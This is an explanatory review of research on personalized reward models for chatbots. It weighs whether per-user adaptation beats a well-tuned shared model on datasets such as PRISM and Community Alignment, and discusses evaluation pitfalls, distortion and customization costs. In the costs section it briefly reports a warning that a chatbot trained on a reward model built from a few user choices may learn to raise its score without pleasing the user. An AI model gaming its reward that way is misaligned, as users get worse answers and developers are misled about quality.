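Eldagla and colleagues corrected LoRe's code so that they could compare it with their own method, reward basis decomposition. With each user's weights split into a population part w̄ and a personal part δ(u), user u's score for a response is

r(x, y, u) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ(u)).

Here e(x, y) is the 4,096-number Skywork embedding of the prompt and response, and V contains the reward dimensions. The researchers call the product Vw̄ the shared direction. It is a single scoring rule for the whole population. Training penalizes the size of Vw̄ and, separately, the average size of Vδ(u).

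Suppose the population's weights are 0.6 on detail and 0.4 on warmth. Ben's weights in the earlier example were 0.3 and 0.7, so his deviation δ(u) is −0.3 on detail and +0.3 on warmth. The population's weights favor the detailed response and Ben's favor the warm one, so adding his deviation reverses the prediction. To see how often such changes improve the predictions, we can set δ(u) to zero for everyone and score the same pairs again.

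On Community Alignment, the reported gains almost never came from adapting to the individual. Eldagla and colleagues tested models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 dimensions on 200 annotators, running each model five times. The off-the-shelf model was 64.0% accurate and the full decomposition about 67%. The personal part lowered accuracy by 0.07 points (standard deviation 0.19), so the shared direction accounted for the whole three-point improvement.

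With one dimension, a user's predictions can change only if their total weight is negative, which happened in 13 of 1,000 cases, so the result there is unsurprising. The personal part didn't help with 20 dimensions either, even though people can differ in many more ways.

LoRe used its extra dimensions to memorize its training comparisons. On the corrected data, its accuracy was 99.5% on those comparisons and 61% on new ones, which was about three points below the off-the-shelf model. The decomposition's accuracy was 72.5% on its training data and 67% on new comparisons.

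The lack of benefit doesn't seem to come from too strong a penalty on personal deviations. Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths, including zero, and found no benefit at any of them. With no penalty, the personal part changed accuracy by −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Too little data per person doesn't seem to explain the result either, since there was no gain among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or among the 37 with at least 250.

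In another test, Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. On the second half's held-out choices, the first half's direction was 67.0% accurate and the second half's own direction was 67.2% accurate, so training on entirely different people made almost no difference to accuracy.

The shared direction may still reflect the dataset more than preferences common to all users. A direction fitted to PRISM was 59.8% accurate on Community Alignment, almost four percentage points worse than the off-the-shelf model. A developer can't assume that a retraining gain measured on one dataset will carry over to another kind of conversation.

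### Sixty newcomers

Eldagla and colleagues also tested adaptation to unseen users. They trained on 140 annotators, froze the dimensions and the population's weights, and fitted only the personal part for each of the other 60. This should favor personalization, since the model only has to learn one person's deviation. The table shows averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the personal gain.

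| Examples from each new user | Shared direction | After adaptation | Personal gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Retraining raised accuracy for new users by 2.9 points, from the off-the-shelf model's 63.8%, without using any comparisons from them. Adding their comparisons never raised it further. With five or ten, accuracy fell, apparently because the model fit chance patterns rather than preferences. The loss shrank with more comparisons, but even with 50, accuracy was no higher than with none.

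### Could the method have missed real differences?

Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on data where they knew personal tastes existed, because a method that can't detect such tastes would show no benefit from personalization even when they are present.

The first experiment used 60 simulated users who liked some traits in a response and disliked others. All the users judged responses from the same pool of 1,200, so a shared model could not do well just by detecting which response had been written for a given user. In one test, a single shared direction predicted users' preferences with 52% accuracy, compared with 58% for another user's direction and 91% for the user's own.

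For the second control, they planted a preference in PRISM's real embeddings. They chose one direction, removed the existing preference along it, and divided users into two groups. They altered the embeddings so that one group preferred responses further along that direction and the other preferred the opposite. With 15 pairs per user, personal scoring rules were 88% accurate and a shared rule was 57% accurate. Without the planted preference, the personal rules were 54% accurate, three points worse than the shared rule.

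These controls show that the method can find strong, simple differences with as little data as PRISM provides. They are weaker evidence that it can find subtle ones. The weakest preference planted in PRISM was half as large as the typical distance between two responses' embeddings. If that distance were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, two responses would typically differ by 1/64 of it along any one direction, so the planted preference was about 32 times that difference. The distance is spread less evenly in real embeddings, but a real difference in taste could easily be much weaker than the planted one.

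The method was also poor at telling individuals apart. It matched only about half of simulated users to their own direction instead of someone else's. It could still predict their choices well, because different people's directions often favor the same response.

Both tests on real people would probably have shown a gain of two points, but they could have missed a gain of half a point. Community Alignment's 200 annotators supplied 9,010 held-out pairs. If the models with and without the personal part disagree on 5% of the pairs, the 95% margin of error on a gain is about ±0.5 points. For the 60 newcomers, who had roughly 2,700 held-out pairs in each run, it is about ±0.8 points.

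All these results also depend on Skywork's frozen embeddings. Skywork's developers trained it to predict which responses people generally prefer, so its embeddings may lack information about traits that please some people and annoy others. The decomposition can only take weighted sums of the embeddings, so it may also miss tastes that change with the subject. The results could differ with another base model. In *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, a user's profile helped with some base models but not others.

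The Community Alignment test also left out the comparisons in other languages, which make up about two-thirds of the dataset. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist, but find that this kind of model can't use them to improve its predictions.

### Do the small gains elsewhere conflict with this?

The methods of Cai et al. and Lee et al. gained between 0.7 and 2.0 points on PRISM and TL;DR. Neither group tested on Community Alignment, so nobody has reported a positive result on the dataset with the clearest null result. On PRISM, Eldagla et al. found that a user's own scoring rule predicted about as well as another user's. A true gain of around half a point on PRISM from adapting to the individual would be roughly compatible with all three papers.

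Some of the gains may also come from better training rather than knowledge of the user. Cai and colleagues never tested their meta reward model without adapting it to each user, so its starting weights could simply be a better shared model than the baseline. However, the model's advantage grew as new users supplied more examples, which suggests that at least some of it is personal.

The evidence for variational reward factorization is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues tested it on unseen PRISM users with one, three, five, seven and nine examples. Its lead over PAL, the best competitor, was largest with one example, at 1.9 points. One choice reveals little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from what the model learned about people in general. Replacing the user's example with another user's would test this. They also trained the whole base model instead of using frozen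 embeddings, so their model could have learned differences between people that Skywork's embeddings don't capture.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between shared and personal gains in an experiment with real people. The researchers invited 530 of PRISM's original participants back two years later to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model. The researchers trained the second on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and the third on the same choices with an embedding for each participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

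| Chatbot | How often participants preferred its first response | Average rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal embedding | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled choices produced about three-quarters of the best chatbot's improvement in ratings, which ran from 0 to 100. The top two chatbots differed by about 1.5 points in ratings, which was statistically significant, but the difference in how often each was the first choice was borderline.

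This suggests that personal embeddings add a little. But the participants were known users who had each supplied many ratings, and they judged complete chatbots, not a reward model's predictions. The two chatbots also had slightly different training objectives, which could explain part of the difference. Kirk and colleagues could have tested this by having participants also judge a chatbot that used someone else's embedding.

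### Checks for a sound claim

Researchers who claim that personalization improves accuracy should tune the shared model as carefully as the personalized one. For example, Eldagla and colleagues fitted an ordinary logistic regression to everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and it was only 57.6% accurate, while the shared direction from their decomposition was 63.3% accurate. If they had used the logistic regression as the baseline, they could have reported a gain of nearly six points from a personalized model whose personal part contributed nothing. A shared baseline can also reveal leaks, since a score close to 100% would suggest that the answers can be predicted from something other than people's preferences.

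The shared model should also receive the full prompt. A request for Bible verses reveals something about the user, and a shared model can learn what people who make such requests tend to like. This matters especially on PRISM, where participants chose their own topics.

Another test is to replace a user's weights or examples with someone else's. Suppose a shared model is 66% accurate and a personalized model is 68% accurate. If the personalized model still scores 68% with another person's weights, the two extra points don't come from adapting to the user. If it falls to 63%, the weights carry information about individuals, but the gain over the shared model is still two points, not the five-point difference between using the user's own weights and someone else's.

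Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured this problem on a different task, sorting news articles into 15 categories. They gave their model six earlier articles associated with the user and compared its accuracy with several alternatives.

| History available to the model | Accuracy | Apparent benefit of the user's own history (points) |
|---|---|---|
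| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other people's articles, matched for category and similar in content | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

The practical gain was 2.3 points over a model trained without histories, which is what a developer who didn't want to use them would build. Replacing a user's history with a random user's made the gain look more than four times as large, mainly because the replacement articles were about the wrong topics and misled the model. Removing the history only at test time also exaggerated the gain, since the model had learned to rely on it. Setting the personal part of a reward model to zero after training could exaggerate the gain in the same way, so Eldagla and colleagues' finding of no benefit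 under this test is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be.

The exaggeration was even greater for users absent from training. In a separate test, Romanova and colleagues found that using such a user's own history improved results by 7.9 points over using a random user's, but by only 0.65 points over using a similar user's (95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2). For users in the training data, the advantage over a similar user's history was 3.2 points. The model may have learned to recognize the users it was trained on instead of how to use a history.

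Researchers should also keep all turns of a conversation on the same side of the split between adaptation and testing. Suppose someone discusses a bereavement and prefers the gentlest response at each of four turns. If the model adapts to three of those turns and is tested on the fourth, it can predict the choice without learning what this person likes on any other subject. Eldagla and colleagues split Community Alignment by turn, so the same conversation could appear on both sides. This should have favored the personal weights, but they still didn't improve accuracy.

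## Is the gain large enough to justify customization?

For most people, a gain of one or two points is too small to justify the effort of teaching a chatbot their preferences. The gain could be large enough for people whose tastes differ sharply from the default, but nobody has measured how many such people there are.

One percentage point of accuracy means a reward model predicts one more comparison in a hundred correctly. If a chatbot wrote two drafts of every answer and showed the user the one the reward model scored higher, someone who asked ten questions a day would see the draft they prefer one more time every ten days.

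The value of that extra correct pick depends on the drafts being compared. Accuracy gives the same weight to a choice between two similar recipes as to a choice between a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. A small personal adjustment reverses a prediction only where the shared model's scores for the two drafts are close. The scores can be close because nobody cares much which draft they get, or because strong opposing preferences cancel out. A correct pick matters far more in the second case.

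### People hidden by the average

An average gain of one point could mean that everyone gains one point, or that 3% of people gain 33 points and the rest gain nothing. Cai and colleagues looked for badly served users by averaging accuracy over the tenth of users whose preferences were predicted worst. On PRISM, their meta reward model was 64.9% accurate for unseen users overall but 37.9% for the worst tenth, well below what guessing would achieve.

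Many users in the worst-scoring tenth may just have been unlucky. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each user has 15 test pairs. By chance, about 4% of users will have six or fewer correct predictions, and another 7% will have exactly seven. The worst tenth, which includes the first group and most of the second, will have an average accuracy of 43%. This figure depends heavily on the number of test pairs per user.

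| Test pairs per user | Accuracy for the worst tenth if true accuracy is 65% for everyone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 43% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 57% |

Cai and colleagues don't report how many test pairs each PRISM participant had. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had about 15 comparisons for each unseen participant. Chance would explain about four-fifths of the gap between the average user and the worst tenth with 15 test pairs per user, and all of it with ten. Models also tend to get pairs from the same conversation right or wrong together, which makes extreme scores more common.

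If the rest of the gap is real, the model predicts the choices of the truly worst-served tenth of users about as well as a coin flip. Some of them may choose inconsistently, and customization wouldn't help those users. A better test would be to identify the worst-predicted tenth on half of the test pairs and measure the model's accuracy for them on the other half. If their low scores were due to chance, accuracy on the second half would be about 65%.

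Cai and colleagues tried to improve predictions for people who are hard to predict by giving them extra weight in training. This raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst tenth and 0.4 points overall, both small gains compared with the variation between random splits.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, the evidence for customization is clearer for the simulated PersonalLLM user who usually disagreed with the majority. A separate model for this user was 36 points more accurate than the shared one. Because the test had eight users, that gain adds only 4.5 points to the average.

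Personalization can also reduce accuracy for one user while serving another well. Group preference optimization was 81% accurate for the same minority user but 46% accurate for another user, for whom the shared model was 82% accurate. These users are reward models, so we can't use their results to estimate how many real people a shared model serves this badly.

### When groups want opposite things

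There are also theoretical reasons to expect that one reward model will serve some people badly. Training on pooled choices fits an average of each group's preferences, weighted by the group's share of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a chatbot trained this way must fall short of the best chatbot for a group by at least an amount proportional to

ε(1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the data and ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of any other group. Small, unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed loss. The proof doesn't establish that the loss is big enough for anyone to notice.

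Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups with opposed preferences, then trained one reward model on different mixtures of the two. The table's last column shows accuracy weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
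| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Accuracy for the minority falls by 28 points between the first row and the last, but the average over users hardly changes, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the drop.

A single reward model can also favor the response that benefits people less on average, because comparisons contain little information about how strongly people feel. Suppose each person's benefit from a response runs from 0 to 1. For 60% of people, response A is worth 0.5 and response B is worth 0.3, while for the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. If people choose by the usual logistic formula, with the benefit gap multiplied by β = 10, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second group almost always picks B. A wins 53% of the pooled comparisons, so the reward model favors it, even though A's average benefit is 0.30 and B's is 0.58.

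Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the ratio between the best achievable average benefit and the one a method achieves its distortion. It is 0.58 / 0.30, or 1.9, in this example. They prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 5 when β is 10. When β is large, the worst case for standard training with one reward model is at least about twice as bad. It can be far worse when training also keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee.

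This is mainly an argument for combining people's preferences better. Gölz and colleagues measure every method against the best single policy, which treats all users alike. In the example, switching everyone from A to B raises the average benefit by 0.28, and giving each person their own favorite raises it by another 0.12.

### Do better predictions produce better responses?

Rezk and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models help a chatbot write what users want. They used reward-guided decoding, in which the reward model steers the chatbot as it writes. At each step, the chatbot proposes its most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the method picks the one with the highest value of

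log probability of the token + λ × reward model's score,

where λ sets how strongly the reward model steers.

They first checked whether this combined score ranked users' chosen responses above the rejected ones. On a version of Reddit TL;DR in which users have one of two stylistic preferences, a simple method with a small network for each user was 77% accurate as a reward model. When it was combined with a chatbot, accuracy fell to between 50% and 55%, below the 62% to 65% achieved using the chatbot's own probabilities.

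Across methods, Kendall's τ between the two kinds of accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31. This means they rank two methods in the same order 54% to 66% of the time, where 50% is chance. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only eight methods. In a similar comparison on PRISM, Rezk and colleagues used just one test pair from each of 139 people.

For a more direct test, they built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. A chatbot wrote a title for each abstract, and they measured how many words that title shared with the author's own, using ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the largest chatbot they tested, which has 7 billion parameters.

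| What guides the chatbot | Reward model's accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, with a different training schedule | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Similar examples from the author, placed in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The 19-point difference in accuracy between the shared model and LoRe did not affect the titles. Putting the author's past examples in the prompt, without a reward model, worked best, but only with the larger chatbots. Today's chatbots are much larger than any in the test.

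The experiment also reveals a problem with using a reward model to evaluate text it helped generate. The shared reward model scored the titles it guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point.

Two features of the test may make reward models look less useful than they are. Most reward models learn from complete responses, but reward-guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones. In Pref-LaMP, the rejected title comes from a different paper, so a model can identify the right title by comparing each one with the abstract, without learning anything about the author's style.

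Choosing among complete drafts avoids the first problem, and personalized selection did help Barreto and colleagues' simulated users. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalized model choosing among 64 drafts beat four general reward models on all nine datasets. Its lead over the best of them was 0.010 to 0.048 on ROUGE-L, a related measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. But a shared model trained on the same data might have done as well.

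*Personalized RewardBench* ranked reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the responses they helped produce, then compared the two rankings. With accuracy measured on filtered PRISM data, the Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.09 when the reward model chose among drafts and 0.14 when it was used to train the chatbot. With accuracy measured on the paper's own benchmark, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.37. All four values are consistent with ranking only six models, which would be too few to establish that one benchmark predicts quality better than the other.

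Human judges have not been very impressed by personalized responses either. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three annotators compared generic answers with answers that took account of facts about a real user, which the annotators had already agreed were relevant. They rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as equal to or worse than the generic ones. Personalized answers from the best chatbots were rated only slightly above neutral on average.

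The researchers then trained reward models to predict these ratings, and their predictions reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the ratings. The annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.325 with one another, which implies that one annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.4 with the average of the other two. The reward models were therefore not far behind a human judge. The annotators were also strangers guessing what someone else would like, so the users themselves might have rated the personalized answers higher or lower.

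The benefit of personalization may depend on how much a user reveals, and personalizing can make answers worse when a chatbot knows little about the user. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared answers written with and without a user's profile. Expressive users preferred the personalized answers 62.8% of the time and critical users 61.3%, but silent users preferred them only 39.5% of the time. Length may be one reason, since most chatbots shortened their answers when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most did worst.

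### What customization costs

The most obvious cost is the user's time. Suppose that seeing a better answer once is worth the effort of making one comparison. The number of answers a user has to receive before the effort pays off is then

comparisons supplied / personal gain.

Cai and colleagues' TL;DR labelers supplied 50 comparisons for a gain of 1.2 points. At ten answers a day, they would need more than a year, or about 4,200 answers, to make up for that effort. Lee and colleagues' unseen PRISM users supplied about ten comparisons for a gain of 1.4 points, so they would need ten weeks, or about 700 answers. Feedback that people give anyway, such as asking for another answer, takes no extra effort, but it is harder to interpret.

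The effect on safety is less straightforward. Dong and colleagues warn that personalization can reduce performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. They took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and trained it further on each preference dataset. The table compares one shared model with a separate model for each user.

| Further training data | Model | Safety accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
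|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Shared | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Separate for each user | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | Shared | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Separate for each user | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | Shared | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Separate for each user | 82% | 77% |

The shared models lost more than the separate ones on every dataset, plausibly because opposed choices act as noise when one model must fit them all. The decline therefore seems to come from further training on preference data, personalized or not. These results are a good reason to retest safety after any retraining, but they don't favor a single default model.

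Customization creates its own safety problems. A developer can test one shared model thoroughly before release, but not millions of personal ones. Cai and colleagues also warn that a reward model based on a few of the user's choices is easier to exploit, so a chatbot trained on it may learn to raise its score without pleasing the user. They suggest adding a shared safety model that can block unsafe responses whatever the user prefers.

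Personal preferences can reveal sensitive information even without a name, and inferred profiles are often wrong. When Zhang, Liu and August had a chatbot extract facts about users from real conversations, it inferred from a single translation request that someone was learning French. Chatbots also marked 40% to 60% of such facts as relevant to a new prompt, while human annotators marked about 20%. Users would need a way to see and correct what the system has inferred.

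Customization could harm society as well as individual users. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that it may mainly benefit people with the skills and money to use it, and could create echo chambers. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting users customize a chatbot within limits set by governments and by the organizations that provide it. These concerns apply more to political and moral content than to length or tone, so a developer could personalize style while keeping stricter limits on political and moral content.

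### Simpler ways to serve different people

The simplest alternative to customization is to improve the shared model, since a retrained model helps new users from their first message. Developers can also change how much each group's choices count in the training data. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, weighting the two groups equally instead of 10:1 raised accuracy by 28 points for the minority and lowered it by 5 for the majority.

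GPT-4 acted for each group and compared answers from a compromise chatbot, which favors the worse-off group, with those from the untrained version. Across three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the compromise chatbot's answers 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 45% to 46% for a chatbot trained on the 10:1 mixture. The majority did no worse. Ordinary training on equal groups achieved 52% to 54% for the second group, so balanced data may account for much of the improvement. Each figure is based on only 50 prompts.

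A few defaults could help when no compromise suits everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that learns what to serve each of several overlapping groups from one comparison per person. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, grouping people by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise.

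For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have been 28% more satisfying than the mix chosen for the whole population. Group-specific mixes reduced this shortfall to 8%, but serving all four coffees equally, which requires no learning, reduced it to 12%. Most of the unfairness therefore came from optimizing for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues found that customization had a larger advantage over the equal mix when a language model rated answers to a science question while playing different personas, partly because the equal mix included two wrong answers.

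Chatbot users could choose among such defaults without revealing their age or gender. If a second default were 70% accurate for the minority in the 10:1 example, accuracy for those users would rise 28 points when they changed one setting. This works only if people can recognize which option suits them and a few options cover the main disagreements. Models hardly benefited from more than two reward dimensions, which is some evidence that a few options would be enough.

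Users can also tell a chatbot what they want. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested o3 as a judge, a PRISM participant's own statement improved its predictions about as much as a description inferred from past choices. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) compared personas learned from feedback with ordinary persona prompts. Three volunteers judged which answers better fitted a stated preference, and the learned personas won about 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Excluding ties, they won 90 comparisons and lost 66, a lead that could just about be due to chance.

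Instructions have limits, because people can't always explain their tastes and chatbots may overreact to a description. In *PRISM-X*, by Kirk and colleagues, participants gave lower ratings to a chatbot with a description of them in its prompt than to the generic one. Examples of what a person likes, which Rezk and colleagues tested, may work better.

### How large a gain would be enough?

The case for a single default is strong if most people are like the average user in these studies. They gain more from retraining than from personalization, and they don't have to supply examples or let anyone store a profile. A developer can also inspect and test one model more easily than many. But a default also favors some views over others. If it always gives a grieving religious user a secular reply, its good average accuracy doesn't help that person.

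Customization is most justified for users who consistently want something the default doesn't provide. If it raised the reward model's accuracy for a user from 42% to 70%, it would make up for the effort of ten comparisons after 36 answers. The datasets may also understate such gains because the responses people compared were often too similar to reveal important disagreements.

Asking people for ten comparisons would be reasonable if it brought a gain of about 5 points, enough for the benefit to match their effort within 200 answers, or three weeks at ten a day. The gain should be over the best shared model, on responses the chatbot actually writes, and without a loss on safety tests. If the feedback came from ordinary use and required no extra effort, one point might be enough for style. No method has shown a 5-point gain for the average unseen user on real choices when only the personalization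 differed.

People who would gain 28 points were probably rare among the Community Alignment annotators. Eldagla and colleagues found that the annotators' average gain from personalization was close to zero, with a margin of error of about half a point. If everyone else's accuracy stayed the same and the model could learn unusual tastes, at most about 2% of the annotators could have gained 28 points. The share could be higher among people whom paid annotation projects don't reach, or on subjects where the default favors one side.

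A developer could let users opt in and then check whether the personalized model predicts their next choices better than the shared one. If the two models disagree on 40% of pairs, about 50 choices give a 90% chance of confirming a 28-point gain for one person. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, a 90% chance of confirming a 5-point gain requires more than 800 choices. For gains that small, the developer couldn't realistically tell any particular user whether customization was helping.
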